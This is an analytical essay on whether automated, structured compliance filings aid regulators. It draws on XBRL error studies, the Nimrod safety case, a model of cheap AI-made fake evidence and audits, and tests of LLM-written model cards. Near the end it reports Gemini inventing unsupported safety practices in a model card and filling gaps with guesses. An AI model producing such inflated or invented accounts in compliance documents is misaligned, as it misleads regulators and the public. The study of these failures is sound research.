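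The findings on ethics codes are similar. More than 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies said they had a code. Schwartz (2001), as described by Krawiec, interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies and concluded that codes changed behaviour only "on very rare occasions". Some employees had never consulted theirs. Schwartz relied on self-reports, and Krawiec acknowledges that many studies finding no effect have the same weaknesses as those finding one.

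This evidence is more than twenty years old and concerns internal programmes, whereas an AI filing also goes to an authority that might read it. It supports the modest claim that having the right documents is weak evidence of good conduct. Krawiec assumes only that a court or regulator can see the documents but not the conduct, not that most managers are cynical.

### Legal judgement inside the software

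Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) moved the argument from the documents to the programs that produce them, focusing mainly on the automated systems that banks used to manage risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Bradley, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, explains that their programmers have to decide what the law means before they can write the code. Regulators often set a principle, such as a duty to manage risk prudently, because they want firms to use judgement. A program needs a rule, so the programmer turns the principle into one. The bank's managers may not fully understand that choice, and the regulator may never see it.

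Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), found the same problem in government's own systems, where programmers altered rules while translating them into code. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2018) gives the example of payroll software that lets an employer round down hourly workers' time to the nearest hour. If someone works 8 hours and 50 minutes a day for 250 days, the software records 8 hours each day, and the employee loses about 208 hours' pay over the year. The records would pass a validation rule, because every entry is a whole number and the totals add up. An inspector who compared the files of 500 employers using the same software would find them consistent, and might mistake that for accuracy.

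Paul and Nandy's pass mark for robustness is one such choice, though an assessor can at least see the figures behind it. A company that sells compliance software has less reason to disclose such figures, because its interpretation of the law is part of the product and a lenient interpretation may attract customers.

Scale makes a wrong interpretation more dangerous but also easier to correct. If 300 providers buy the same software, one mistake in it will appear in 300 filings, but an authority that examines the software once can have them all corrected. If 300 compliance officers worked by hand, they would make different mistakes, and the authority would have to find each one separately. Bamberger's own remedies, in Bradley's summary, leave room for automation. He wanted more transparency, regulators with better technical knowledge, and closer work between regulators and firms, with a recognised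 place for human judgement.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The design flaws responsible were introduced between 1969 and 1989.

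The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have identified the danger. A safety case sets out a machine's hazards and argues that its operators have them under control. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for every type of military aircraft. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a ministry team did the third, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

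The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose how many when it handed the work over. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team failed to read them carefully. Almost everyone assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

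No AI was involved, but the ministry already kept its hazard log in an electronic database, CASSANDRA. Automatic checks on such a log could have helped at some stages, but not at the most important one. The table traces the entry for the duct, Hazard H73.

| Stage | What happened | Could software have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | BAE left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" | Yes, by listing unfinished entries |
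| Handover | BAE did not disclose how many hazards were unfinished | Yes, by counting the unfinished entries |
| Independent review | QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | Perhaps, from a log of who had opened them |
| Final classification | The ministry's team marked H73 "Tolerable" | No, because "Tolerable" was a permitted entry |

By the end, a search for open hazards would not have found H73, even though nobody had made the aircraft safer. An official who viewed the log on a good dashboard might have trusted it more than an official who read it in binders.

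In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the wider failings of military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and argued that the machine was safe when they should have looked for reasons why it might not be. In some cases secretaries at the consultancy had prepared the text, which a language model could do in minutes. At the Nimrod's base, the engineers and crews had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed.

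The same faults appeared outside the armed forces. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector's evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. They also seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, and called them invaluable when properly used. He proposed to rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, give maintainers and operators a major role, and have the services write them instead of industry. The services could write them because the ministry operated the aircraft. An AI regulator doesn't operate the systems it supervises, so the nearest equivalent would be for a provider's own engineers to write the file instead of an outside vendor. Automation works against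 this if it spares the engineers from thinking about the hazards.

The armed forces took up some of this in the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for air systems, which has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. But it is hard to know how typical the Nimrod was, because a safety case that works doesn't lead to an inquiry. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe safety cases as accepted practice in hazardous industries, but cite research that found little evidence that they work as a tool for regulators.

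### When a convincing imitation costs almost nothing

The Nimrod's paper exercise was expensive, but sceptics of automated filing worry about what will happen when anyone can produce such paperwork cheaply. In the standard economic analysis, called signalling, a document can distinguish good firms from bad ones without anyone checking it, as long as bad firms find it too costly to produce.

Suppose approval to sell an AI system is worth 40 to a provider, in any unit of money, and the regulator approves any convincing file. A careful provider has already done most of the necessary testing, so real evidence costs it only 10. A careless provider has done none and would have to pay experts 60 to invent a consistent set of results, logs and explanations, which is more than approval is worth. If AI cuts that cost to 5, faking the file becomes profitable.

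| | Careful provider, real evidence | Careless provider, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of approval | 40 | 40 |
| Cost before AI | 10 | 60 |
| Gain from filing before AI | 30 | −20 |
| Cost with AI | 10 | 5 |
| Gain from filing with AI | 30 | 35 |

Before AI, only careful providers file. If 80 providers out of 100 are careful, the regulator receives 80 files and can trust all of them. With AI, it receives 100 equally convincing files, of which 20 are false. Reading a file no longer helps the regulator tell whether a provider is careful, because the chance is still 80 per cent, the same as before it read the file.

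Imitation loses money as long as it costs more than 40, so a fall from 60 to 45 would make no difference, but a further fall to 35 would make it profitable for every careless provider. At 35, imitation would also save careful providers 5 compared with real evidence, so some may stop collecting the evidence even though they could.

The sceptics' own literature gives reason to doubt the figure of 60. If the signs of compliance were already easy to mimic in 2003, as Krawiec thought, careless companies were filing long before AI. A provider that could buy a consultant's template for 20 would already gain 20 by filing, so cheaper imitation would raise its profit without changing its decision to file. AI would then do the most damage where imitation used to be hard, such as in detailed test logs that have to agree with one another, and the least in general policy statements, which were always easy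 to copy.

### How much checking would restore the signal

The regulator can make imitation costly again with audits. Suppose it audits each filing with probability *p* and fines a provider 200 for an imitation. The expected cost of imitating is then 5 + 200*p*, and imitation stops paying once

5 + 200*p* > 40, so *p* > 35/200 = 17.5 per cent.

With 1,000 providers, that means auditing more than 175 of them. But any audit rate above 2.5 per cent would keep careful providers honest, because they compare 5 + 200*p* with the 10 that real evidence costs them.

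These figures assume that an audit always detects an imitation, that a provider always pays the whole fine, and that it keeps the value of its approval even when caught. They also assume that a genuine file never fails an audit. The required rate depends heavily on the first three assumptions.

| Assumption | Audit rate needed to deter imitation |
|---|---|
| Every audit detects imitation, fine of 200, approval kept | More than 17.5% |
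| The same, but a provider that is caught also loses the 40 | More than 14.6% |
| An audit detects only half of imitations | More than 35% |
| An audit detects only 15% of imitations | No rate is high enough |
| The provider can pay only 50 of the fine | More than 70% |

Detection is the difficult part, because the imitation is assumed to be convincing and an auditor who only reads the file will find almost nothing. That puts the regulator in the fourth row. The auditor has to go outside the file, for example by rerunning the tests, asking for the original logs or interviewing the engineers. AI may make reading the file much less work without helping as much with these other checks. FedRAMP completed 13 reviews in the first phase of its new scheme, so 175 audits of this kind would be a large undertaking.

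The example also assumes that careless providers know they are careless and weigh the fine against the gain. Most of the people who worked on the Nimrod seem to have believed the aircraft was safe. A fine for false evidence will hardly deter someone who thinks the evidence is a formality and the conclusion is true. An audit of such a provider helps mainly by finding the fault, which the provider then has to correct.

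### Disclosure as a cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil stated the conditional view most fully in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of public disclosure rules on subjects from food labels to toxic emissions. They argued that disclosure works as a cycle in which someone finds the information, understands it and acts differently because of it, and the organisation that disclosed it then notices that reaction and changes its conduct. If any stage fails, they argued, the disclosure is useless even when the data are good.

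Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are one of their main examples. Diners see a letter grade in the window when choosing where to eat, so a restaurant with a poor grade loses customers and its owner has a reason to clean the kitchen. Researchers still dispute how much the grades reduced food poisoning. The comparison with AI filings also has an important weakness, because a county inspector visits the kitchen before awarding a grade, while an AI provider writes its own filing.

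The same cycle applies to AI filings, though the user would usually be an official. Suppose 100 files each contain a sign of a serious fault, such as much lower accuracy for one group of people. Staff have time to open 30 of them, notice the problem in 15, and get 9 providers to fix it. Structured data lets software open all 100. If staff then notice half of the faults and resolve 60 per cent of those, 30 systems improve. But if the office has only enough lawyers and engineers to pursue nine cases, nine systems improve, as before. Supporters of structured filing tend to have the first outcome in mind, and sceptics the second.

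Regulators could also rely less on the documents. In *Regulating Compliance Robots*, Morse discusses tax software and argues for laws that require a result, such as confidentiality or protection against fraud, and make firms liable when their automated systems fail to deliver it. She points to state lawsuits over companies that steered users of free tax filing towards paid products. Such liability works like the fine in the example, except that a harmful outcome triggers it and nobody has to prove that a file was false. It works well when victims can recognise the harm. But an applicant rejected by a biased loan model may never learn why, so the authority still needs evidence from inside the company.

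The conditional view can become a truism, since a defender could explain any failure afterwards by claiming that nobody had checked properly. It is useful only if it predicts where filings will be good or poor. For instance, it predicts that a provider will write more accurately in the fields that officials question than in those they ignore. Sceptics would instead expect providers to learn which answers satisfy officials and to supply those.

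Proponents of all three views expect formatting errors to fall as software improves and companies to reuse text, so finding either would not help to choose between the views. They disagree about whether the filings' contents stay true and specific, and about what makes regulators act.

| | Structured filing strengthens oversight | Automation hollows filings out | Checking decides |
|---|---|---|---|
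| Accuracy | Validation rules and data taken directly from systems reduce errors of substance as well as form | Filings become tidier while their claims drift from practice | Accuracy improves mainly in fields that someone tests against outside evidence |
| Template reuse | Common wording makes filings easier to compare, so real differences stand out | Wording converges until one provider's file could serve for another's | Text stays specific where officials send generic answers back |
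| Regulator uptake | Cheaper reading leads regulators to examine more filings and act on more of them | Regulators treat receipt of a file as compliance and inspect less | Use depends on staff, powers and tools, and better filings follow use |
| Self-documentation | Records from the running system are more reliable than a person's description of it | Providers choose measurements they will pass, or generate the evidence | Records deserve trust if outsiders can repeat the tests and false ones carry a real penalty |

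## How accurate are structured financial filings?

US companies have tagged their accounts since 2009, and practice and automatic checks have reduced some kinds of mistakes more than others. Sign errors, such as a positive figure entered as negative, became much rarer once companies had free software to test for them, but companies still put some figures under the wrong tag. Researchers usually look for errors by comparing tagged figures with the printed accounts or with one another, which doesn't test whether companies reported their finances honestly.

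### The early filings

Accounting professors Bartley, Chen and Taylor checked some of the first tagged reports by hand (*Avoiding Common Errors of XBRL Implementation*, Journal of Accountancy, 2010). They compared tagged annual reports with the official versions for the first 22 US companies to submit relatively complete ones, under a voluntary programme in 2006. In 2008 they repeated the check for the 11 companies that had filed every year. Almost all the companies had made significant errors that the later compulsory rules would not have allowed. These volunteers were using early software and an early taxonomy, and accuracy had improved by the first compulsory filings in 2009, though SEC staff still saw many of the same mistakes.

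An XBRL filing normally lists which figures add up to which totals, so software can redo the sums. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) rechecked the sums in the first compulsory filings, from 400 large companies, and found that a quarter contained totals that did not match their parts. The main cause was confusion about whether values should be positive or negative. For example, a company might print costs of 840 in brackets to show that they are subtracted from revenue of 900. The value tagged as costs should be positive 840, because the list of sums already subtracts it. If the company copies the brackets as a minus sign, software calculates 900 − (−840) and gets 1,740 instead of a profit of 60.

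XBRL US counted errors differently, running an automatic test on about 3,400 filings submitted up to September 2010. It found 18,695 mistakes, according to the magazine CFO. The filings contained more than 1.6 million tagged facts, so the error rate was just over 1 per cent, or five to six errors per filing. A low rate per fact can still mean many errors in a long filing. Companies had to increase their tagged items from about 300 to about 3,000 in their second year, and at the same rate a filing with 3,000 items would contain about 35 errors.

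These filings contained thousands of errors, and *XBRL mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) examines whether companies make fewer with practice. Its comparison of voluntary and compulsory filings suggests that they do. But software and the taxonomy were improving in the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the filers' experience from that of better tools.

### One filing, eight mistakes

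The example of an invented fuel distributor shows which mistakes an addition check can find. Its balance sheet, printed in thousands of dollars, lists cash of 120, unpaid customer bills of 80, petrol inventory of 100, and total current assets of 300. The company makes one mistake at a time, and after each one, software adds the three items and compares the sum with the listed total.

| Mistake | What the software adds up, in dollars | Caught? |
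|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign on the petrol | 120,000 + 80,000 − 100,000 = 100,000, against a total of 300,000 | Yes |
| Wrong scale on the petrol only | 120,000 + 80,000 + 100 = 200,100, against 300,000 | Yes |
| Wrong scale on every figure | 120 + 80 + 100 = 300, against 300 | No |
| Petrol left untagged | 120,000 + 80,000 = 200,000, against 300,000 | Yes |
| A figure in a footnote left untagged | Nothing, because the figure belongs to no total | No |
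| Wrong tag: petrol labelled as finished goods | 300,000, against 300,000 | No |
| Needless custom tag: "FuelInTanks" | 300,000, against 300,000 | No |
| Two typing errors: bills of 90, petrol of 90 | 300,000, against 300,000 | No |

The check finds three of the eight, and only if the company has told the software that the three items should add up to the total. Bartley, Chen and Taylor warned that companies often left out such relationships and that XBRL could not express all of them. The wrong tag for petrol is adapted from one of their examples. The taxonomy had a narrower tag for petroleum, but a filer who searched for "inventory" could easily settle on the tag for finished goods.

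The error in the third row is the most serious, because every dollar amount is a thousand times too small but the arithmetic is still correct. It can happen when a filer leaves out the setting that tells software the figures are in thousands. Detecting it requires a number that the mistake didn't affect. Suppose the distributor has 600,000 shares, made a profit of $60,000 and reports earnings per share in full as $0.10. Without the setting, software reads the profit as $60, divides it by 600,000 shares and gets $0.0001. A rule that compared this with the reported $0.10 would reject the filing. A comparison with last year's accounts would also work, unless last year's filing had the same error.

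Earnings per share are a common source of scale errors. British companies often print them in pence, while the standard tag is in pounds, so 10 pence should be tagged as 0.1. Deloitte's *Could you spot the error in an ESEF filing?* describes several filings that gave 10 instead, which software reads as ten pounds a share. The *Structured digital reporting factsheet 2026* from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, still lists this among the most common errors. The printed report looks right, so a person who reads only that version won't notice the error.

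American companies have made larger versions of the same mistake. The bank Pinnacle Financial Partners overstated dozens of figures by a factor of 1,000 in a single filing, according to Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014). The data firm Calcbench found scale errors in about 8 to 12 per cent of filings and wrong signs in about half, according to the blog post *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*. Yet in Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year end XBRL filings*, Calcbench's co-founder, Alex Rapp, called scale errors the most common problem in filings from early 2015. Either Calcbench counted errors differently in the two cases, or the error rates changed greatly within a short time.

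Language models that extract figures make similar errors, and automatic checks miss them for similar reasons. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about 90 recent US filings. For each answer, the model had to give a page and an exact quotation containing the number, which software then checked. Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value and still passed every check. When the models answered without retries or extra reasoning, 57 per cent of these errors were in scale or units, and 30 per cent came from the wrong period or column of the right line. Letting a model try again after a failed check raised its accuracy slightly but did not reduce the number of wrong answers that passed.

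### Rules that companies can run before filing

The Data Quality Committee, which XBRL US set up in 2015, writes the group's free validation rules. The SEC's own validation mainly checks that its system can accept the document. The committee's rules also check the content, catching wrong negative values, conflicting dates, and tags that the accounting standard-setter has retired. Companies don't have to use the rules.

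The committee published its first rules in September 2015. Errors in the data those rules covered fell by 64 per cent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, according to XBRL US's *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* (2016). The fall was 70 per cent among the largest companies and 60 per cent among smaller ones. XBRL US was judging its own product and had no comparison group of companies without access to the rules. Still, such a large fall within months of the rules' publication is unlikely to be a coincidence.

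The number of errors found also depends on the rules used to check for them. XBRL US explains that negative-value errors appeared to rise in 2017 because the committee had added rules for more items. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that around 2020 the committee found at least one error in 34 per cent of recent filings. That share isn't comparable with the earlier figure of a quarter of filings with faulty sums, because the committee tests for much more than addition. The rules are still changing. The committee met in October 2026 to approve version 31, and XBRL US is now collecting comments on version 32, which has eight more checks for companies that use US accounting rules.

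The SEC can also refuse a faulty filing. Since 16 March 2026, its system has suspended filings with wrong or incomplete filing-fee data instead of only issuing a warning (XBRL US, 2026). Such a rule is easiest to defend where the right answer is clear, because suspending every filing with a doubtful tag would also block companies that had good reasons for the tag they chose.

It is less clear that removing rule errors makes the important figures more accurate. *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors* (Foshag, 2025) compared annual reports that broke the committee's rules with reports that did not. Foshag found no sign that the errors left some investors worse informed than others or made share prices slower to reflect information. This was mainly because rule errors had little connection with a material loss of precision in the figures investors care about, and less because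 investors made limited use of tagged data. So most rule errors are probably harmless, and a fall in their number is weak evidence that the important figures are accurate.

### Custom tags

A needless custom tag leaves the figure correct but excludes it from comparisons. *Flex or Break?* (Debreceny et al., 2011) examined custom tags in a subset of SEC filings from April 2009 to June 2010. Of these tags, 40 per cent were unnecessary because the US taxonomy already had a tag with the same meaning. Another 21 per cent combined or split existing tags. New concepts made up 30 per cent, though many of those were only variants of concepts already in the taxonomy.

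Under SEC rules, companies may not create a custom tag just because they prefer different wording. *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of short notes by SEC staff, tracks the share of custom tags in annual reports. Across all companies, the share fell from 20 per cent in 2014 to 17 per cent in 2019. In 2020 it rose to between 19 and 21 per cent, depending on the category of company. According to XBRL US (2025), the share was 18 per cent in 2023 and 17 per cent in 2024, and larger companies had the lowest rate, at 16 per cent.

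The latest rate is similar to the 2019 rate, but the two are not directly comparable. The notes up to 2020 say that staff left text tags out of the calculation, while the notes since 2021 no longer list them among the exclusions. *For The EU* (CFA Institute, 2021) reports a much higher figure from some users, who said that about 30 per cent of data elements were custom, but it does not describe how they counted. None of these rates measures how many custom tags are unnecessary, though software could help to find out. *FinTagging* (2025) describes a method that compared nearly 200,000 custom tags from 2009 to 2022 with the standard ones and found plausible replacements for a substantial proportion. An accountant would still have to decide whether each custom tag and its suggested replacement mean the same thing.

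Some custom tags reflect careful reporting. A practitioner's blog post, *Perception that All Extensions are Bad is Misperception* (2013), describes a company that used them for half the facts in its note on commitments and contingencies. The company was disclosing more than the accounting rules generally require, so the official dictionary had no tags for the extra information. Custom tags can also indicate a complicated business. FEI Daily's *Measuring Accounting Disclosure Complexity with XBRL* summarises a study by Hoitash and Hoitash, which found that filings with more tags overall and more custom tags had more complex accounting and lower quality.

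*Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (December 2025) found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags in their annual reports (10-Ks). Companies that used custom tags excessively were more likely to receive comment letters, in which SEC staff question a filing. After this scrutiny, companies used a smaller proportion of custom tags, and the custom tags the SEC had reviewed made the reports more informative for investors. The researchers conclude that excessive use reflects deficient disclosure, which SEC review reduces.

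Complexity could explain part of the link between custom tags and SEC letters, since a complicated company may need more custom tags and also give SEC staff more to ask about. It explains the later drop in the rate of custom tags less well, because companies don't usually become simpler after a letter. But companies with an unusually high rate one year tend to have a lower one the next, even without a letter. The study supports the view that whether filings stay accurate depends on checking. Researchers could test that view by following companies with equally high rates and comparing those that received a letter with those that didn't.

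### What European regulators find

Listed companies in the EU file their annual reports in the European Single Electronic Format, which uses Inline XBRL. A company that creates its own tag must link ("anchor") it to the closest broader tag in the official taxonomy, so that software can at least identify the kind of item.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, reports errors found by people, which complement American counts made by software. In 2025, national regulators examined the tagging of 613 companies, about a fifth of those that must tag their accounts, and took action against 80 (ESMA, 2026). In 74 cases they told the company to correct the problem in a future report. Only four companies had to file again, so most of the faulty data presumably stayed in circulation.

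For a closer look at balance sheets, the regulators examined 88 companies from 25 countries.

| Problem in the balance sheet or related notes | Companies or cases, out of 88 companies |
|---|---|
| Tag did not match the item | 12 |
| Tags in the balance sheet and the notes disagreed | 10 |
| Compulsory tag missing from a note | 6 |
| Needless custom tag | 6 |
| Amount of money left untagged | 5 |
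| Custom tag anchored to the wrong standard tag | 3 |
| Wrong sign, scale or accuracy setting | 2 |

Checking that the figures add up would not catch some tagging errors. One company tagged an item that included goodwill as "intangible assets other than goodwill". Another marked every line of its balance sheet as involving related parties, such as its owners or directors, although none did.

The regulators chose these companies based on risk, so the numbers can't be used as error rates for Europe. The low number of sign errors may partly reflect the exercise's focus on the balance sheet, since ESMA notes that these errors are more common in the profit and cash flow statements, which contain more negative items. Even so, the errors that remained were mostly in the choice of tag, as one would expect if software had already removed many of the mechanical ones.

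The evidence from the UK is similar. The FRC (2025) found that companies had resolved basic errors from earlier years but still struggled with more complex tagging. In its 2025/26 review, *Structured Digital Reporting*, the FRC found companies choosing tags by the wording of the label instead of the accounting meaning. This mistake is particularly relevant to automation because simple tagging programs are best at matching words.

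### How one wrong choice becomes twelve

Companies rarely choose their tags from scratch. Bartley, Chen and Taylor found that companies in the voluntary programme often used their first XBRL documents as the template for later ones and repeated the errors. A preparer who rolls a file forward enters new amounts and dates but keeps the mapping, which assigns a tag to each line of the accounts.

If the fuel distributor labels its petrol as finished goods in its first filing, it will repeat the mistake in each quarterly and annual report, for a total of 12 filings after three years. A check against the previous filing will find nothing unusual, because the tag hasn't changed, and a chart of the company's inventory will look smooth. ESMA found a related problem in its 2025 examinations. Some companies had reused the previous year's file without updating its anchors to the current taxonomy.

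Reusing tags from earlier filings preserves correct choices as reliably as errors, so a company whose accountants map every line well in the first year has a sound basis for later filings until the taxonomy or the business changes. But that first mapping is difficult. In 2010, the US taxonomy had about 17,000 elements, including more than 50 for interest income and more than 20 for cash and cash equivalents. A larger taxonomy reduces the need for custom tags but gives filers more ways to pick the wrong standard tag.

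Mistakes may also spread from one company to another through tagging software. Researchers train models to suggest tags using examples from companies' past filings. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) warns that errors in those examples can distort both training and testing. If many companies mislabel an item in the same way, a model may learn the mistake, and the test will count it as correct.

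### Whether auditors make a difference

The EU, the UK and the United States use the same technology but have different rules on whether auditors must check the tags. In the EU, auditors must state whether the tagging of the consolidated accounts complies with the rules in all material respects, as the software company CoreFiling explains. The UK government exempted companies from this in December 2020, according to XBRL International's *UK delays Audit of iXBRL Tagging*, though a company can pay for a check voluntarily. In the United States, the SEC's 2009 rule does not require auditors to check the tags either, although they do examine the human-readable accounts. In a 2016 survey of members of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 77 per cent of respondents wanted some level of assurance over XBRL reports.

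An audit doesn't remove all errors. The 80 European companies that faced action in 2025 were subject to rules that provide for one. *XBRL-based Reports, Audit, Report Quality* (2024), another practitioner's blog post, describes wrong signs, unsuitable tags and even balance sheets that don't balance in European reports that should have been audited. Part of the explanation may be that auditors approve filings "in all material respects", which allows small mistakes. In other cases, the company may have submitted a different version from the one audited. The IFRS Foundation's presentation *Data quality in ‘ESEF/UKSEF’ digital financial statements in Europe* refers to evidence, confirmed by auditors, that some companies did this, and suggests electronic signatures as a remedy.

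Whether audits reduce errors is less clear. In its *ESEF report 2023*, IRIS CARBON, which sells tagging software, attributes falling quality partly to the lack of compulsory audits in countries like the UK. But it also found the most discrepancies in Denmark, an EU member, where nearly all the reports it examined had at least one. British companies got rid of many basic errors without a compulsory audit. Countries also differ in their software, deadlines and regulators, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an audit. A better test would apply the same rules to similar companies before and after one country made audits compulsory.

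Auditing probably brings some benefit, because an auditor who knows the business can see that petrol is not finished goods, while checking that the figures add up would miss this. The size of the benefit is unknown.

### An AI filing without a balance sheet

Errors like these would be much harder to detect in AI filings. Researchers could call 40 per cent of early custom tags unnecessary only because they could compare them with an official taxonomy. AI has no equivalent, so nobody could show that a provider had used the wrong tag for "robustness". Researchers might therefore find very few tagging errors even if every provider meant something different by the word.

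AI providers would also benefit less from practice than companies that file financial reports. A listed US company reports every quarter and can correct the mistakes from one report in the next. A provider of a high-risk AI system writes the technical documentation for that system and then updates it, and a small provider may do this for only one product.

AI test results have no double-entry bookkeeping either, but a regulator could create some arithmetic by asking for the counts behind each score. Take the loan model from the first section, with an accuracy of 91.2 per cent on 12,000 past applications. That means 10,944 correct answers. Suppose the provider also reports two groups of applicants:

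| Group | Applications | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 7,544 | 94.3% |
| B | 4,000 | 3,400 | 85.0% |
| All | 12,000 | 10,944 | 91.2% |

If an employee types 95 per cent for group B, software can multiply it by 4,000, get 3,800 correct answers instead of 3,400, and reject the filing. It couldn't detect the error if the filing gave only the three percentages. The check adds almost no work, because the test program has to count the answers anyway.

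A check that the figures add up would still miss the AI equivalent of a balance sheet whose figures are all a thousand times too small. If the provider leaves the difficult applications out of the test set, the scores for both groups rise together and every row and column adds up. In finance, a person can find a scale error by comparing the tagged figure with the printed accounts, which auditors have normally checked against the company's books. An AI provider's printed documentation would contain the same inflated 91.2 per cent as the structured version. To find the problem, a regulator would need to run the model on applications that the provider had not chosen.

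## How accurate is compliance documentation written or assessed by AI?

A language model that writes a compliance document may misreport its source material, for example by copying 4,000 test cases as 40,000. It may also accurately report material that is wrong or out of date. A document is faithful if it matches its sources, and true if it matches the system it describes. Researchers have mostly measured faithfulness, because they can check it by comparing two texts, while checking truth requires access to the system.

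### Model cards for 48 popular models

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write model cards for 48 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. They removed the existing card from each model's folder and gave Gemini the remaining readable files, such as settings and code, plus the research paper if there was one. Gemini had to fill in a standard template of about 30 entries and cite a source for every piece of information. If the files didn't contain the answer, it had to write "Insufficient information".

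A jury of language models then checked each entry against the files the card cited. The main jurors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. Gemini may have been biased because it was checking its own work. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54 per cent). The other 22 had one to three faulty entries each, with an average of 1.4.

That makes about 31 faulty entries in all. Gemini left roughly a third of the entries blank, so about 3 per cent of the 1,000 or so it filled in were wrong. A typical card had 21 filled entries, and if each has a 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 21 are right is 0.97²¹, or 53 per cent. At the same rate, only about 14 per cent of documents with 65 entries would be free of errors.

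| Type of fault | Share of faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The card doesn't match the source it cites | 60% | Wrong dataset sizes or training settings |
| The card goes beyond its sources | About 23% | Gemini inferred from a model's name that it specialised in a language |
| The jury couldn't confirm the citation | About 17% | Two sources gave different vocabulary sizes |

The researchers, not Gemini, caused about half of the faults in the last row by removing or shortening files before passing them to the jury.

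Toma and colleagues didn't check by hand whether the jury's verdicts were right, and a companion experiment suggests that the jury may have been lenient. The researchers asked an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, to rearrange the 48 original cards to fit the template without adding anything. People who checked the results found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 entries, or 10 per cent. The jury had found faults in only 2 per cent of the generated entries, with blank entries included in both totals, although writing a card from scratch is harder than rearranging one. The use of an older model probably explains part of the difference, and the human checkers may also have counted smaller faults.

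The invented content was most common in the entries on intended users and ethical considerations. In ten cards, Gemini copied the template's instructions into the ethics entry. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card. A regulator would have more reason to worry about an invented safety practice than about a wrong training setting.

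Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than a year old, and newer models probably copy figures more accurately. But they can't do much to fill in blank entries if nobody has run the tests needed to complete them. Gemini left the entry for results on combined groups, such as older women, empty in 41 of the 48 cards, and the human authors had left it empty in 44.

### What the research paper contributed

Toma and colleagues also tested which files Gemini depended on by removing one kind at a time and regenerating the cards. They scored how close each new card was in meaning to the first version, where 1 is identical. The median score was 0.95 without the settings files and 0.91 without the research papers. For comparison, repeated runs of the rearranging task with nothing removed had scored 0.97.

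Only 26 of the 48 models had a paper. When Gemini worked without the paper, it left the description of the test data blank in 23 of those 26 cards and the performance measures blank in 21. It could not explain the choice of training data in any of them. A settings file records how many layers a model has, but the reasons for choosing a dataset are available only if a developer has written them down. Gemini was largely condensing existing documentation, so a small company that has never written any would get a card full of blanks, or probably guesses if it told Gemini to complete every entry.

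The choice of models makes the result look better for the same reason. The researchers started with 944,178 models, took the 1,000 most popular, and kept only those whose existing cards were in English and had at least 1,000 words of description. Three-quarters of the English cards were too short. The researchers needed good human-written cards for comparison, but developers who write long cards are also more likely to publish papers and keep their files organised. Toma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for less well-documented models. The 54 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for the average model on Hugging Face.

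*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found the same weakness. It used 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Ten language models wrote cards from the papers alone, and the study compared these with reference cards based on all three sources. The best performer was Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Language-model judges gave its model cards 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, but it filled in only 79 per cent of the fields in the reference cards. On average, the ten models filled in less than half of the fields on ethical considerations and less than half of those on maintenance. The EU AI Act requires similar information on risk management and on monitoring after sale.

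Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even a faithful model leaves things out. They are weaker evidence for the trade-off the paper describes between faithfulness and completeness, because Qwen came first on both. The best model's cards barely improved when it was given the other two sources, which suggests that it failed to find information scattered through long documents. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so a stronger one might find more of it.

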